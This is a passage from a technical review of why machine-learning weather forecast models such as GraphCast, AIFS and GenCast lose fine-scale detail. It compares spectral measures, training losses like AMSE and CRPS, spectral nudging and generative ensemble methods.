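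Physical inconsistency could be another cause, since most learned models do not conserve mass or energy exactly. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) tested corrections that make FuXi, a learned model from China, conserve both. Without the corrections, FuXi lost energy at wavenumbers above 40, or wavelengths shorter than about 1,000 km at the equator, and the loss grew with lead time. The corrected version had the same spectrum but smaller forecast errors, so extra smoothing did not produce the improvement.

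### Rain and clouds

Wind varies smoothly enough for a spectrum to describe it well, but rain is zero over most of the globe and jumps to high values in small patches. Csontos, Leelőssy and Varga (2026) therefore added a more direct measure in *Quantification of 6-hour precipitation field smoothing in deterministic Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasts*. They blurred ERA5's rain maps with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings, until the maps were as smooth as the forecast. The amount of blurring needed measures the forecast's smoothness. They applied this measure to six-hour rain totals from AIFS and from the mean of ECMWF's ensemble.

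Outside the tropics, AIFS was as smooth as the ensemble mean over the lead times in its training loss, as the theory predicts. In the tropics, the two did not match at any lead time. Csontos and colleagues also examined heavy rain by fitting an exponential curve to the global distribution of rain intensities, and found the same difference between the regions. Large weather systems produce most of the rain in the middle latitudes, while most tropical rain comes from convection, in which warm air rises in columns a few kilometres wide. Csontos and colleagues conclude that learned models can predict only processes on a large enough scale and smooth out the smaller ones.

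This reading is plausible, but the comparison is weaker in the tropics. AIFS learned from ERA5, whose rain is least reliable where few observations constrain it. The ensemble mean is also a doubtful estimate of the true conditional mean there, because ECMWF's model represents convection with an approximate formula. A mismatch between AIFS and the ensemble mean could therefore come from errors in either one.

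A cloud forecast that uses satellite images avoids the first problem. Kimpara, Bagheri and colleagues (2026), in *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space*, trained a network to predict infrared images of cloud-top temperature from a weather satellite over the Americas and the Atlantic. The network forecasts in 10-minute steps on a 10 km grid. It takes the large-scale weather from ERA5 as an extra input, but both the training target and the reference for the spectra are the satellite's own measurements.

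The forecasts matched the observed spectrum at wavelengths above 1,000 km. One hour ahead, they had about as much energy as a physics-based model at all scales above 20 km. Three hours ahead, they clearly had too little energy below 100 km, while the physics-based model's spectrum had hardly changed. The loss of detail that takes days to appear in global wind forecasts therefore appears within hours for clouds, which are much less predictable.

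Kimpara and colleagues trained on single steps because training on several steps would have smoothed fast-changing clouds even more. Single-step training still loses a little detail in each step, and a three-hour forecast takes 18 steps. If each step removed 2% of the energy at some wavelength and nothing replaced it, the forecast would lose 11% of that energy in one hour and 30% in three. Longer steps would mean fewer losses, but the model would have to predict more change in each step.

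### Why effective resolutions differ between papers

These wavelengths come from different definitions. Bonavita, like Selz and Craig, describes where a forecast's spectrum visibly departs from the reference. Others set a threshold, such as 75% for Subich and colleagues or 50% for Kasteleyn and colleagues. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues plot a ratio of amplitudes, which is the square root of an energy ratio, so a value of 0.7 on their scale means that about half the energy is lost.

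The choice of cut-off makes a large difference because the energy of a smooth forecast declines gradually over a wide range of wavelengths. Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated effective resolutions for the same forecasts with four cut-offs. The table gives their results in kilometres for five-day forecasts of winds about 5.5 km above the ground, with ERA5 as the reference.

| Energy remaining at the cut-off | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | NeuralGCM |
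|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 541 | 367 | 315 |
| 50% | 931 | 507 | 315 |
| 70% | 1,668 | 852 | 315 |
| 90% | 2,859 | 1,820 | 1,820 |

GraphCast's effective resolution changes by a factor of five from the most lenient cut-off to the strictest. NeuralGCM's stays at 315 km, the shortest wavelength its coarser grid can represent, for three of the four cut-offs. At the 90% cut-off, NeuralGCM ties with Pangu-Weather at five days but is coarser at ten days, at 2,502 km against 1,668 km. Kasteleyn and colleagues chose 50% partly because stricter cut-offs react to small fluctuations in the spectrum. Their figure of 931 km for GraphCast is compatible with the 1,250 km that Subich and colleagues report using a stricter cut-off.

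The choice of cut-off also explains why NeuralGCM looks good in one study and ordinary in another. Selz and Craig, who count even small departures from the reference, place it among the models that depart between 1,000 and 500 km. NeuralGCM's training loss covers five days, longer than GraphCast's, but includes a term that penalizes excess smoothing. At the 50% cut-off, the model loses no further resolution over ten days. A long training window therefore doesn't smooth a forecast if the loss discourages smoothing.

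Effective resolution also depends on height and on the variable being forecast. In GraphCast's five-day forecasts, it is about a third finer for winds 1.5 km above the ground than for winds at 5.5 km, and coarser for humidity than for wind at the same height.

The choice of reference data is another source of disagreement between measurements. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a study of tropical cyclones, found that the analysis ECMWF used to start its 2025 forecasts had much more fine-scale energy than ERA5 in near-surface wind and sea-level pressure. When Kasteleyn and colleagues replaced ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analysis, the effective resolutions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast changed by less than 10%. A second score, which compares the whole spectrum on a logarithmic scale and equals zero for a perfect match, changed far more. At 12 hours, it fell from 0.71 to 0.05 for HRES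 and rose from 1.4 to 2.1 for Pangu-Weather. HRES had appeared to have excess energy mostly because ERA5 is smooth.

### Too much energy, and energy in the wrong places

Some learned forecasts have too much fine-scale energy, which averaging cannot produce. In WeatherBench 2, this happened with geopotential, a measure of the height of a pressure surface, and the excess grew with lead time. Rasp and colleagues do not explain it, but a likely reason is that the true geopotential field has so little fine detail that even slight noise from the network exceeds it. Wind speed depends on how steeply the pressure surface slopes, so where wind energy falls with wavenumber $k$ as $k^{-3}$, geopotential power falls as roughly $k^{-5}$. Halving the wavelength then cuts geopotential power to about 1/32, compared with 1/8 for wind.

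A single effective resolution can be misleading, as it is for FuXi. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that its ten-day forecasts had lost half of their energy at 3,639 km but had more energy than ERA5 at the finest scales, which they suspect is noise at individual grid points. Effective resolution depends only on where energy first drops below the cut-off, so it makes these forecasts look extremely smooth and misses the noise. The FuXi runs with and without conservation corrections lost fine-scale energy instead, so the noise may depend on how developers train and run the model.

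A simpler version of Kimpara and colleagues' cloud model, without the ERA5 input, smoothed more than the full model and also produced spurious waves about 50 km long, which grew between the one-hour and three-hour forecasts. The team expects that training on several steps would reduce the noise but increase smoothing. Total energy over a broad band of wavelengths could hide both errors, because the spurious energy could offset the missing energy.

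A spectrum measures how strong the waves are at each wavelength, but not where their crests fall. A forecast can therefore match the observed spectrum at every wavelength and still lack storms, whose strong cores form where the crests of many waves coincide. If 100 waves of amplitude 1 have their crests at the same point, they add up to 100 there. If each wave shifts by a random distance, the sum at any point is typically about 7, though the spectrum is unchanged. A global spectrum also averages over regions, so too much energy over the tropics can offset too little elsewhere.

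A correct spectrum can also come from the wrong process. In the atmosphere, motions at short wavelengths pass energy to longer ones. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*, tracked how the energy at each wavelength changed during five-day forecasts from several probabilistic models. GenCast, AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3, the probabilistic successor of FourCastNet, had realistic amounts of energy. Up to about wavenumber 50 (800 km), their energy changed much as it did in ECMWF's ensemble. At shorter wavelengths, ECMWF's ensemble lost energy, but the learned models did not follow this pattern, and GenCast and AIFS ENS gained energy at the finest scales. The starting states may explain part of the difference, because ECMWF's ensemble begins with added fine-scale disturbances that fade, while the learned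 models began from ERA5. The test also used a single starting date and a 1° grid, so it is stronger evidence that the models differ from ECMWF's ensemble than that they differ from the real atmosphere.

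## Training experiments that change one ingredient

GraphCast and NeuralGCM differ in their networks, grids, training data and losses, so comparing their spectra cannot show which difference preserved the small-scale detail. A cleaner test is to change one part of a single model's training and measure the detail again. In these tests, missing fine-scale energy depends mostly on the loss, while surplus energy near the grid scale seems to depend more on how the network represents the atmosphere internally.

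### Removing the reward for damping

The modified loss of Subich and colleagues starts from the squared error written as a sum over wavenumbers. They rearrange each wavenumber's share into two parts:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y) = \sum_k \left[\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{PSD}_k(x)} - \sqrt{\mathrm{PSD}_k(y)}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{\mathrm{PSD}_k(x)\,\mathrm{PSD}_k(y)}\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{Coh}_k(x,y)\bigr)\right]$$

The first part is an amplitude error, which is zero when the forecast $x$ has as much energy as the truth $y$. The second part is a penalty for misplaced waves, which is zero when the coherence is 1. However, the factor in front of that penalty contains the forecast's own energy, so a network can lower the penalty by shrinking any wave it cannot place. Subich and colleagues replace the factor with the larger of the two energies:

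$$\mathrm{AMSE}(x,y) = \sum_k \left[\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{PSD}_k(x)} - \sqrt{\mathrm{PSD}_k(y)}\right)^2 + 2\max\bigl(\mathrm{PSD}_k(x),\mathrm{PSD}_k(y)\bigr)\bigl(1-\mathrm{Coh}_k(x,y)\bigr)\right]$$

For a wave with a natural amplitude of 1 and a coherence of 0.6, ordinary squared error is lower for the damped forecast in the earlier example (0.64) than for the full-strength one (0.80). Under the adjusted mean squared error (AMSE), the damped forecast scores 0.16 + 0.80 = 0.96, while the full-strength one still scores 0.80. Exaggerating the wave also raises the AMSE, because both terms grow once the forecast has more energy than the truth. AMSE has no settings to tune and is zero only for a perfect forecast.

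The best forecast under AMSE is still a best guess. To raise the coherence, the network must put each wave where it is most likely to be, much as the conditional mean does, and the amplitude part then raises the pattern to its natural strength. Forecasts of Storm Eunice, which struck north-west Europe in February 2022, fit this description. Subich and colleagues filtered out the long waves, leaving mainly structures of 800 km and shorter. The retrained version of GraphCast produced very similar structures to the original, but they were stronger. Because AMSE compares energy summed over the whole globe, a forecast could in principle satisfy it with waves that are too strong in predictable regions and too weak elsewhere.

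### Retraining GraphCast

Subich and colleagues took the published 0.25° GraphCast and continued its training with AMSE on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021. They began with single six-hour steps and lengthened the rollout in stages to 12 steps, or three days. This took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, while models of similar size need about a year to train from scratch. They tested the retrained model on data from 2022.

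Five days ahead, the original GraphCast had lost a quarter of its energy at a wavelength of 1,250 km. The retrained version smoothed slightly at intermediate scales but recovered at finer ones, and at long lead times it had too much energy at wavelengths shorter than about 160 km. Subich and colleagues give 160 km as the new effective resolution, so the improvement from 1,250 to 160 km is between two different measures, one based on missing energy and the other on surplus energy. A version retrained only on single steps had much more surplus energy, which gave it an effective resolution of about 450 km on the surplus-energy measure, and its waves were less coherent with the truth.

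A matching spectrum is weak evidence because the retrained model's loss rewards it directly. Tests of properties outside the loss are more informative. The original model made tropical cyclones from June to September 2022 too weak, and the error grew with lead time. The retrained model's cyclones were about as strong as those in the ECMWF analyses, and it placed them as accurately as the original did. It also forecast Storm Eunice better 3.5 days ahead, whereas the original made the storm too weak and too smooth.

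Subich and colleagues also compared five-day forecasts with measurements from weather stations in North America. The original model's surface winds were too weak at every percentile, especially in summer. The retrained model's winds matched the distribution in the ECMWF analyses, but the winds in those analyses are also too weak. In winter, the 98th percentile of wind speed was about 11.5 m/s at the stations and 10 m/s in the analyses, a gap that retraining on the analyses cannot correct.

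The accuracy test used lagged ensembles of nine forecasts, started 12 hours apart and valid at the same time. The table gives the CRPS at five days for the original model and for three versions retrained on the same 12-step schedule with different losses.

| Version of GraphCast | Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature, 850 hPa (K) | Humidity, 700 hPa (g/kg) | Eastward wind, 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
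| Original | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Retrained, squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Retrained, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Retrained, AMSE | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

Retraining with ordinary squared error produced more than half of the improvement in geopotential and temperature, so that share came from extra training alone. Absolute error gave the best scores for humidity and wind, although its forecasts were still much too smooth. One likely reason for the good scores is that the first term of the CRPS is the members' average absolute error, which this version was trained to reduce. Of the three losses, only AMSE restored the fine-scale energy, but there is little sign in the scores that this energy made the forecasts more accurate.

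AMSE had little effect on the RMSE of the lagged ensemble's mean. AMSE did worse on rain at short lead times. Rain is never negative and falls in patches, so a sum of waves represents it poorly.

Subich and colleagues started from a network that was already trained. They suggest that using AMSE from the beginning might teach a network to place fine waves better, because training would expose it to more of them, but that the smoothing caused by squared error may stabilize early training. They have not tested either idea, since that would require training a model from scratch.

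### FastNet's three changes

Dunstan and colleagues tried three changes to FastNet's loss, first separately and then combined. FastNet's grid, at about 1°, is coarser than GraphCast's, so the experiments do not cover the finest scales that AMSE restored there. They do directly measure how much the changes increase RMSE for single forecasts.

First, they trained a finished FastNet further with AMSE, adding weights to keep any one variable from dominating and to make errors in short waves count for more. Energy recovered at wavenumbers 10 to 100 (wavelengths of about 400 to 4,000 km), and the RMSE rose by only a few percent. Forecasts of Hurricane Ian had stronger and more realistic peak winds, but the central pressure still did not fall far enough, probably because of the coarse grid.

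AMSE training also made FastNet's errors in storm depth and wind speed more consistent with each other. A deeper storm should have stronger winds, but among the strongest winds of 2022, the original model more often combined a storm that was too deep with winds that were too weak. After AMSE training, the model more often combined a shallow storm with weak winds.

The spectral loss did not remove a spurious rise in energy near wavenumber 100, which corresponds to the 2° spacing of FastNet's internal mesh. The effect was clearest in the geostrophic wind, the wind implied by the slope of the pressure field. In forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023, this wind had a honeycomb pattern that matched the positions of the mesh points. The score for spectral error improved with lead time where the rise in energy partly offset the smoothing.

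For the second change, Dunstan and colleagues added the horizontal gradients of each field to the loss. Taking a gradient multiplies a wave's amplitude by its wavenumber, so errors in short waves count for more. The honeycomb disappeared from the Ciarán forecasts, even five days ahead, and the rise in energy almost vanished for most variables. The network and its mesh had not changed. A new loss can therefore fix a fault that comes from the network's design, so the fix does not prove that the old loss caused the fault.

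The gradient terms worked best when included from the start of training, but even then the RMSE was higher than the baseline's. At long lead times, this version also placed Ciarán's centre well to the west of its true position. Adding the terms only at the end of training raised the RMSE quickly and reduced the pattern only after about 30% as many further steps as the main training had used.

The third change replaced the two wind components in the loss with speed and direction, and gave speed five times the weight. This reduced the bias toward slow winds that comes from averaging the components. The strongest winds were still too rare, and direction became less accurate in strong winds.

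The combined version, FastNet v1.1, kept the benefits of each change with an RMSE very close to the original's, so the increases in RMSE from the separate changes did not simply add up. Dunstan and colleagues did not try to find the best settings and describe the experiments as a proof of principle.

### NeuralGCM's losses and its physics solver

NeuralGCM combines a solver for the equations of motion with an unusual loss, so either could explain why its deterministic version keeps more detail than most such models. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) describes a loss with three main ingredients. The first is a squared error computed after filtering both the forecast and the truth to remove waves too short to predict at each lead time. The filters are based on how fast errors in HRES grow at each wavenumber. A misplaced 400 km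 wave therefore adds nothing to this error at lead times when its position is unpredictable. The second ingredient compares the energy at each wavenumber, and the third penalizes errors that persist from one forecast to the next.

Kochkov and colleagues then retrained a coarse 2.8° version without some of these ingredients. When they trained it on plain squared error, the RMSE improved by several percent, but over 15 days the humidity spectrum in the tropics fell further and further below ERA5's. This version still used the solver, so solving the equations of motion does not by itself prevent smoothing. This is probably because the network corrects the solver's result at every step and can use that correction to damp waves. The shortest wave that a 2.8° grid can represent is about 630 km long, so this experiment does not test the smaller mesoscale.

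They also removed the solver and kept the network, and forecast errors rose regardless of how much training data they used. This comparison puts the network at a disadvantage, because it processes each column of air separately and cannot easily learn how wind carries air sideways. They measured errors but not spectra, so the solver's contribution to fine detail is still unknown. Kochkov and colleagues suspect that the solver helps, because the energy term in the loss sharpened forecasts despite its small weight. The solver already moves energy between scales, so a slight correction may be enough to keep the spectrum realistic.

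### Surplus energy and the design of the network

Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues (2026), in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*, put more emphasis on the network. They accept that averaging removes energy, but argue that two design choices add false energy at short wavelengths. The first is the coarse internal grid that many models use. On a coarse grid, short waves can look like long ones, an effect called aliasing. A 500 km wave sampled every 400 km looks exactly like a 2,000 km wave. The network's calculations mix up the two, which creates false detail when it returns to the finer grid. The second is the common practice of predicting only the change from one state to the next. Any fine-scale error in the old state carries over, and the predicted change adds its own.

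Their model, Mosaic, avoids both by predicting the next state directly and processing the data at full resolution before coarsening it. Ordinary attention, the core operation of a transformer, compares every point with every other, which takes too much computation on a large grid. Mosaic instead compares blocks of neighbouring points and makes detailed comparisons only between the most relevant blocks. Mosaic is also probabilistic and trained on the CRPS, so its realistic spectrum does not come from its network alone.

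Zhdanov and colleagues isolated the two design choices by training one variant with a coarser internal grid and another that predicts the change. They measured near-surface wind energy one day ahead at the shortest wavelength on the 1.5° grid, relative to ERA5:

| Model | Type | Energy relative to ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Probabilistic | 0.97 |
| Mosaic with a coarser internal grid | Probabilistic | 1.02 |
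| Mosaic predicting the change | Probabilistic | 1.00 |
| ArchesWeather-Mx4 | Deterministic | 0.47 |
| Stormer | Deterministic | 0.24 |

The two design choices change the energy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the two deterministic models, which come from other groups, are missing half or more of it. The variants therefore do not support the idea that network design causes most of the smoothing, though the deterministic models differ from Mosaic in many other ways. The evidence against the two designs is the shape of their energy curves, which rise toward the shortest wavelengths while Mosaic's stays steady. The version of Mosaic tested on this grid takes 24-hour steps, so the measurement came after a single step, before fine-scale error could build up over a longer forecast.

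In a separate set of smaller training runs, the coarser internal grid raised the average error of six-hour forecasts by 3.9%. Replacing the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, with a more common one raised it by 5.4%, but 50% more training closed most of that gap. Differences of a few percent can therefore reflect how quickly a network learns as well as what it can represent. This applies to any experiment that gives each version one training run of fixed length.

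### Letting a physics-based model supply the detail

Another remedy, spectral nudging, leaves the learned model as smooth as before and uses its forecast to guide only the longest waves in a physics-based model. The physics-based model's own equations then produce fronts and storms that fit the improved large-scale flow. The hybrid forecasts in the World Meteorological Organization's comparison used this method. At Canada's weather service, Husain and colleagues (2024) nudged the physics-based model's temperature and wind toward GraphCast's at wavelengths above about 2,250 km. Their forecasts gained up to 34 hours of large-scale skill and kept realistic small-scale structure.

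ECMWF has since tested the method on its own model. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, nudge only wavelengths above 2,000 km and only below the stratosphere. At full strength, the equation for a nudged wave is

$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial t} = P(X) - \frac{X - X_{\text{AIFS}}}{\tau}$$

where $X$ is the strength of the wave in temperature or in the rotation of the wind, $P(X)$ is the change that the physics-based model calculates, $X_{\text{AIFS}}$ is the learned forecast and $\tau$ is 12 hours. If the two forecasts differ by 1 K, the extra term closes the gap at a rate of 1/12 K per hour. The nudging builds up over roughly the first 12 hours, because the physics-based model is more accurate on its own just after the start.

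Polichtchouk and colleagues ran ten-day forecasts every day from June 2024 to February 2026. Nudging added 12 to 18 hours of large-scale skill outside the tropics and up to 1.5 days in the tropics, for about 13% more computing. On day ten, the hybrid's kinetic energy spectrum closely followed that of the physics-based model, while AIFS Single had too little energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 km. The hybrid predicted cyclone tracks better than the physics-based model, and its storms were similar in strength. In forecasts of Storm Amy made almost five days before it reached Scotland in October 2025, AIFS Single underestimated the strongest winds there, and the hybrid came closest to the observed storm structure. But like any single sharp forecast, a hybrid forecast can put small storms in the wrong place.

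Polichtchouk and colleagues trained a special version of AIFS to guide the hybrid, using rollouts of up to 36 hours. When they tried longer rollouts, such as the 72 hours used for the operational AIFS, the model damped even waves longer than 2,000 km too much. This supports the theory that the lead times in the loss determine how much a model smooths, even at scales much larger than a front or storm core.

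### Sharpness and good ensembles

Many researchers see probabilistic forecasting as the solution to overly smooth forecasts. Dunstan and colleagues point to studies in which probabilistic training removed the loss of fine-scale energy, and they suggest that it may also remove some of the trade-offs between sharpness and accuracy. Subich and colleagues instead treat sharp forecasts and good ensembles as separate problems. They point out that a physics-based model's single forecasts are already sharp without an ensemble. They also cite a large ensemble that Mahesh and colleagues (2024) made from 29 separately trained networks, which was well calibrated although every member was too smooth.

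Their retrained GraphCast shows that a learned model can be sharp without sampling. The case for the reverse, that smooth members can form a good ensemble, is weaker. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the truth behaves like one more member, so each member must have as much energy as the truth at every wavelength. An ensemble of smooth members can still look well calibrated overall, because long waves contain most of the variability and dominate the usual scores. But at 200 km, its members would be too similar and have too little energy. Sharp members are therefore necessary but not sufficient for good calibration at fine scales.

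AMSE training increased the spread of the lagged ensembles, which helps because deterministic learned models usually produce too little spread. But the version trained only on single steps also had more spread, and its five-day CRPS for geopotential was 94.7, much worse than the original model's 84.3, so some of its extra spread was noise. Lagged ensembles are also an imperfect test because their members start at different times, and the older forecasts are less accurate.

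Spectral nudging handles large and small scales separately. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026), each member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble follows its own member of the learned ensemble AIFS ENS at large scales, because pulling every member toward the same learned forecast would make them too similar. The physics-based model still generates the small scales, and random changes to its physics add uncertainty there.

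A direct comparison of AMSE and the CRPS would require training the same network separately with each of them and with squared error, then measuring each version's spectrum and its calibration at each wavelength. Zhdanov and colleagues came close by training the same network with squared error and with the CRPS. For that pair, though, they report only the error of six-hour forecasts, which was 0.9% lower with the CRPS, and averaging still removes little detail at six hours.

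## How generative forecasters keep fine detail

A generative model draws one possible outcome at a time, so training does not push it to damp a wave whose position is uncertain. Different ensemble members can have the wave at full strength in different places. Developers train such models in two main ways. GenCast learns to remove noise from a weather map, while AIFS ENS, WeatherNext 2 and FourCastNet 3 learn to minimize the CRPS of a small ensemble.

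### One 12-hour step of GenCast

GenCast begins each forecast step with random noise over the whole globe and turns it into a map of how the weather will change over the next 12 hours. Each variable is scaled so that its changes have a standard deviation of 1. On the same scale, the starting noise has a standard deviation of 80, so it hides the changes completely. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) presents the model, and the earlier preprint, *GenCast*, gives the details.

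A neural network takes in the noisy map, the current state and the state 12 hours earlier, and estimates what the map would look like without noise. The sampler moves the noisy map part of the way toward this estimate, which lowers the noise, and then runs the network again. After 20 such refinements the noise is gone. Each refinement uses the network twice, except the last, for a total of 39 runs. GenCast then adds the result to the current state:

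$$X^{t} = X^{t-1} + S\,Z^{t}$$

Here $X^t$ is the weather state at step $t$, $Z^t$ is the finished map and $S$ undoes the scaling. For rain, GenCast generates the 12-hour total directly. The new state becomes an input to the next step, which starts from fresh noise. A 15-day forecast has 30 steps and takes 1,170 network runs, or about eight minutes on one chip.

The developers chose 12-hour steps because ERA5 takes in observations in 12-hour blocks. Two states from the same block differ less than two states from neighbouring blocks, so shorter steps would have mixed changes within a block with changes between blocks.

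Different noise produces a different ensemble member. The developers found that the ensemble worked fairly well even when every member started from the same analysis, which would make a deterministic model return identical forecasts. Small changes to the starting states improved the ensemble further.

### How squared error can teach a distribution

To train the network, the developers take a real 12-hour change $Z$ from ERA5, add noise $\epsilon$ of a randomly chosen strength $\sigma$, and have the network recover $Z$. Leaving out the weights for grid area and variable, the loss is

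$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(\sigma)\,\bigl\|D(Z+\epsilon;\;X^{t-1},X^{t-2},\sigma)-Z\bigr\|^2\right]$$

where $D$ is the network's estimate and $\lambda(\sigma)$ sets how much each noise level counts. This is a squared error, so the best estimate is still a mean. However, it is the mean of the changes that fit the noisy map as well as the two earlier states, and the noisy map narrows the possibilities as the noise falls.

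The storm that will hit either town A or town B shows how this works. Let $z$ be 1 if the storm hits A and −1 if it hits B, and let the network's input $x$ be $z$ plus noise of strength $\sigma$. The estimate with the lowest squared error is $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$. At the starting noise level of 80, a typical $x$ of 80 gives an estimate of 0.0125, which means almost exactly half a storm in each town. This is the blurred forecast that a deterministic model would return. At a noise level of 0.5, an $x$ of 0.9 gives 0.999, or nearly a full storm at A. In between, the random noise tips the estimate towards one town, and each refinement strengthens that lean. Both towns are equally likely to be favoured, so about half of the members end up with the storm at A.

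The general argument rests on a relation that Sambamurthy and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Lazy Diffusion*, derive for Gaussian noise:

$$\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x) = \frac{D(x)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

The left side is the slope of the log-probability of noisy maps at noise level $\sigma$. A network that gives the right mean at every noise level therefore gives this slope everywhere, and the slopes determine the whole distribution. The sampler uses them to turn pure noise into a realistic map.

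ERA5 contains only one outcome for each starting state. Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *ArchesWeather & ArchesWeatherGen*, argue that this is enough to train a generative model because the record since 1979 contains many starting states and the network generalizes between them. This argument is weaker for rare weather because the record has few similar cases.

### Typhoon Hagibis

*GenCast* compares forecasts of humidity about 3 km above the ground for a time hours before Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan on 12 October 2019. One day ahead, individual GenCast members are sharp, look much alike and have spectra close to ERA5's. Fifteen days ahead, when no forecast can predict a typhoon's position, the members are still sharp and their spectra are still close to ERA5's.

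The mean of 50 members is somewhat blurry after one day and much blurrier after 15, with too little energy at short wavelengths. GraphCast's single forecast looks similar and also loses short-wavelength energy. The sharp members and the blurry mean come from the same network on the same grid, so only averaging can explain why the mean is smoother. The resemblance is therefore strong evidence that averaging also makes GraphCast smooth. The members' spectra match ERA5's, but this is weaker evidence that the members are realistic, because ERA5 is itself too smooth.

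### Training on the CRPS

GenCast's repeated refinement is slow. A faster approach gives the network random numbers along with the current state and produces a forecast in one run. The network must then be trained with a loss that blurred forecasts do not minimize, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

Suppose that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the ensemble follows a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation $s$. The expected CRPS is

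$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}-\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

| Ensemble spread $s$ | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| 0 (every member at the mean) | 0.80σ |
| 0.5σ | 0.61σ |
| σ (calibrated) | 0.56σ |
| 2σ | 0.66σ |

A network that always returned the mean would have the lowest possible squared error, but its CRPS would be about 40% worse than that of the calibrated ensemble, so training on CRPS does not push a network toward predicting the mean.

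During training, the developers can afford to run only a few members, and the ordinary CRPS formula then favours too little spread. In the bell-curve example, its lowest value comes at a spread of 0.38σ for two members and 0.89σ for 16. The "fair" version of the score corrects for this. For two members $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|\bigr)$$

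This is zero when the outcome lies between the two members, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. Placing the members far apart does not reliably lower it, because each member gets its own random numbers and the network cannot ensure that one lands above the outcome and the other below. If the spread is too wide, both will often land far off on the same side.

The fair score has a flaw with two members, because it is zero whenever one of them equals the outcome exactly, however far off the other is. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind AIFS ENS, therefore uses an "almost fair" score, 95% fair and 5% ordinary, so that the other member's error still counts slightly. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) starts with the ordinary score and 16 members, then switches to the fair score and two members once training is stable.

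*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Functional Generative Networks (FGN), the method behind WeatherNext 2. FGN uses the fair score with two members throughout. The three methods differ most in where they introduce randomness.

| | AIFS ENS method (0.25°) | FGN | FourCastNet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input | New noise at each point of the internal grid | 32 numbers for the whole globe | Eight noise fields that vary smoothly in space and time |
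| Members in training | 2 | 2 | 16, then 2 |
| What the CRPS grades | Grid points | Grid points | Grid points and individual waves |
| Longest rollout in training | 72 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |

In the first two methods, random numbers vary the size of the adjustments made by the network's normalization layers, which rescale and shift its internal values. Each member therefore comes from a slightly different network. FGN also trains four separate networks and draws an equal share of the members from each, to represent uncertainty about the right network as well as about the weather. A much simpler source of randomness can also work. *U-Cast* (Ruhling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu) trains a standard network on absolute error, then briefly on the CRPS while randomly switching off parts of it to make the members differ.

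Training on long rollouts smooths forecasts under squared error, but the CRPS does not favour this smoothing because the best forecast at 72 hours is the full range of outcomes at that time. Lang and colleagues compared their CRPS-trained model with a similarly designed version of AIFS trained on squared error. The squared-error version lost fine-scale energy in temperature as lead time increased, while the CRPS version's spectrum barely changed.

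That comparison changes both the loss and the random input, and the two are hard to separate. Without random input, all ensemble members would be identical and the CRPS would equal their absolute error, and training on that also smooths forecasts.

### Spatial structure from a point-by-point score

A CRPS computed separately at each point gives the same score to a realistic ensemble and to one whose values have been shuffled among its members independently at each point, which turns the maps into speckle. Even so, the members of all three models look like real weather.

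FGN's random input probably explains its result. Each state has about 87 million values, but all the differences between members come from 32 numbers, which affect the network in the same way at every location. The network therefore cannot draw an independent value for each point and can change the forecast in only 32 independent ways, each affecting the whole globe. Alet and colleagues speculate that the easiest way to get the spread right everywhere under this constraint is to learn how the weather in different places varies together.

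FGN was also tested on averages over areas 120 to 3,828 km wide. The average of 100 points, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 0.1 if the points vary independently and 1 if they rise and fall together. An ensemble speckled with independent noise at each point would therefore have far too little spread in its area averages, even if its forecasts for single points were good. FGN's CRPS for area averages was 8.7% better than GenCast's on average. Even a smaller version of FGN, with a single network and no rollouts in training, beat GenCast on nearly all measures, so it is unlikely that the rollouts taught the model its spatial structure.

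AIFS ENS has no such tight limit because it draws new noise at every point of an internal grid with about 1° spacing. Later layers of the network combine information from neighbouring points, which probably turns the noise into larger patterns, but Lang and colleagues do not test this. Alet and colleagues point out that this kind of noise adds its own fine-scale variation.

Bonev and colleagues put spatial structure into the loss. They split each map into waves, calculate the CRPS of every wave's coefficient, and add this to the CRPS at the grid points. Each coefficient depends on the whole map, so a shuffled ensemble would score badly because it would have too much energy in short waves and too little in long ones. NeuralGCM's ensemble version uses a similar term but filters out the shortest waves because they are hard to predict. Bonev and colleagues found that NeuralGCM blurs those waves,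 so training on the CRPS does not preserve detail at wavelengths that the loss leaves out.

After 15 days, the spectrum of a FourCastNet 3 member was within 20% of ERA5's at all wavelengths, averaged over 2020. Bonev and colleagues credit both the loss and the network's design, but they did not train versions that would separate their effects. The loss is computed separately for each point and each wave, and neither part directly measures how different waves line up, the alignment that gives a storm its strong core.

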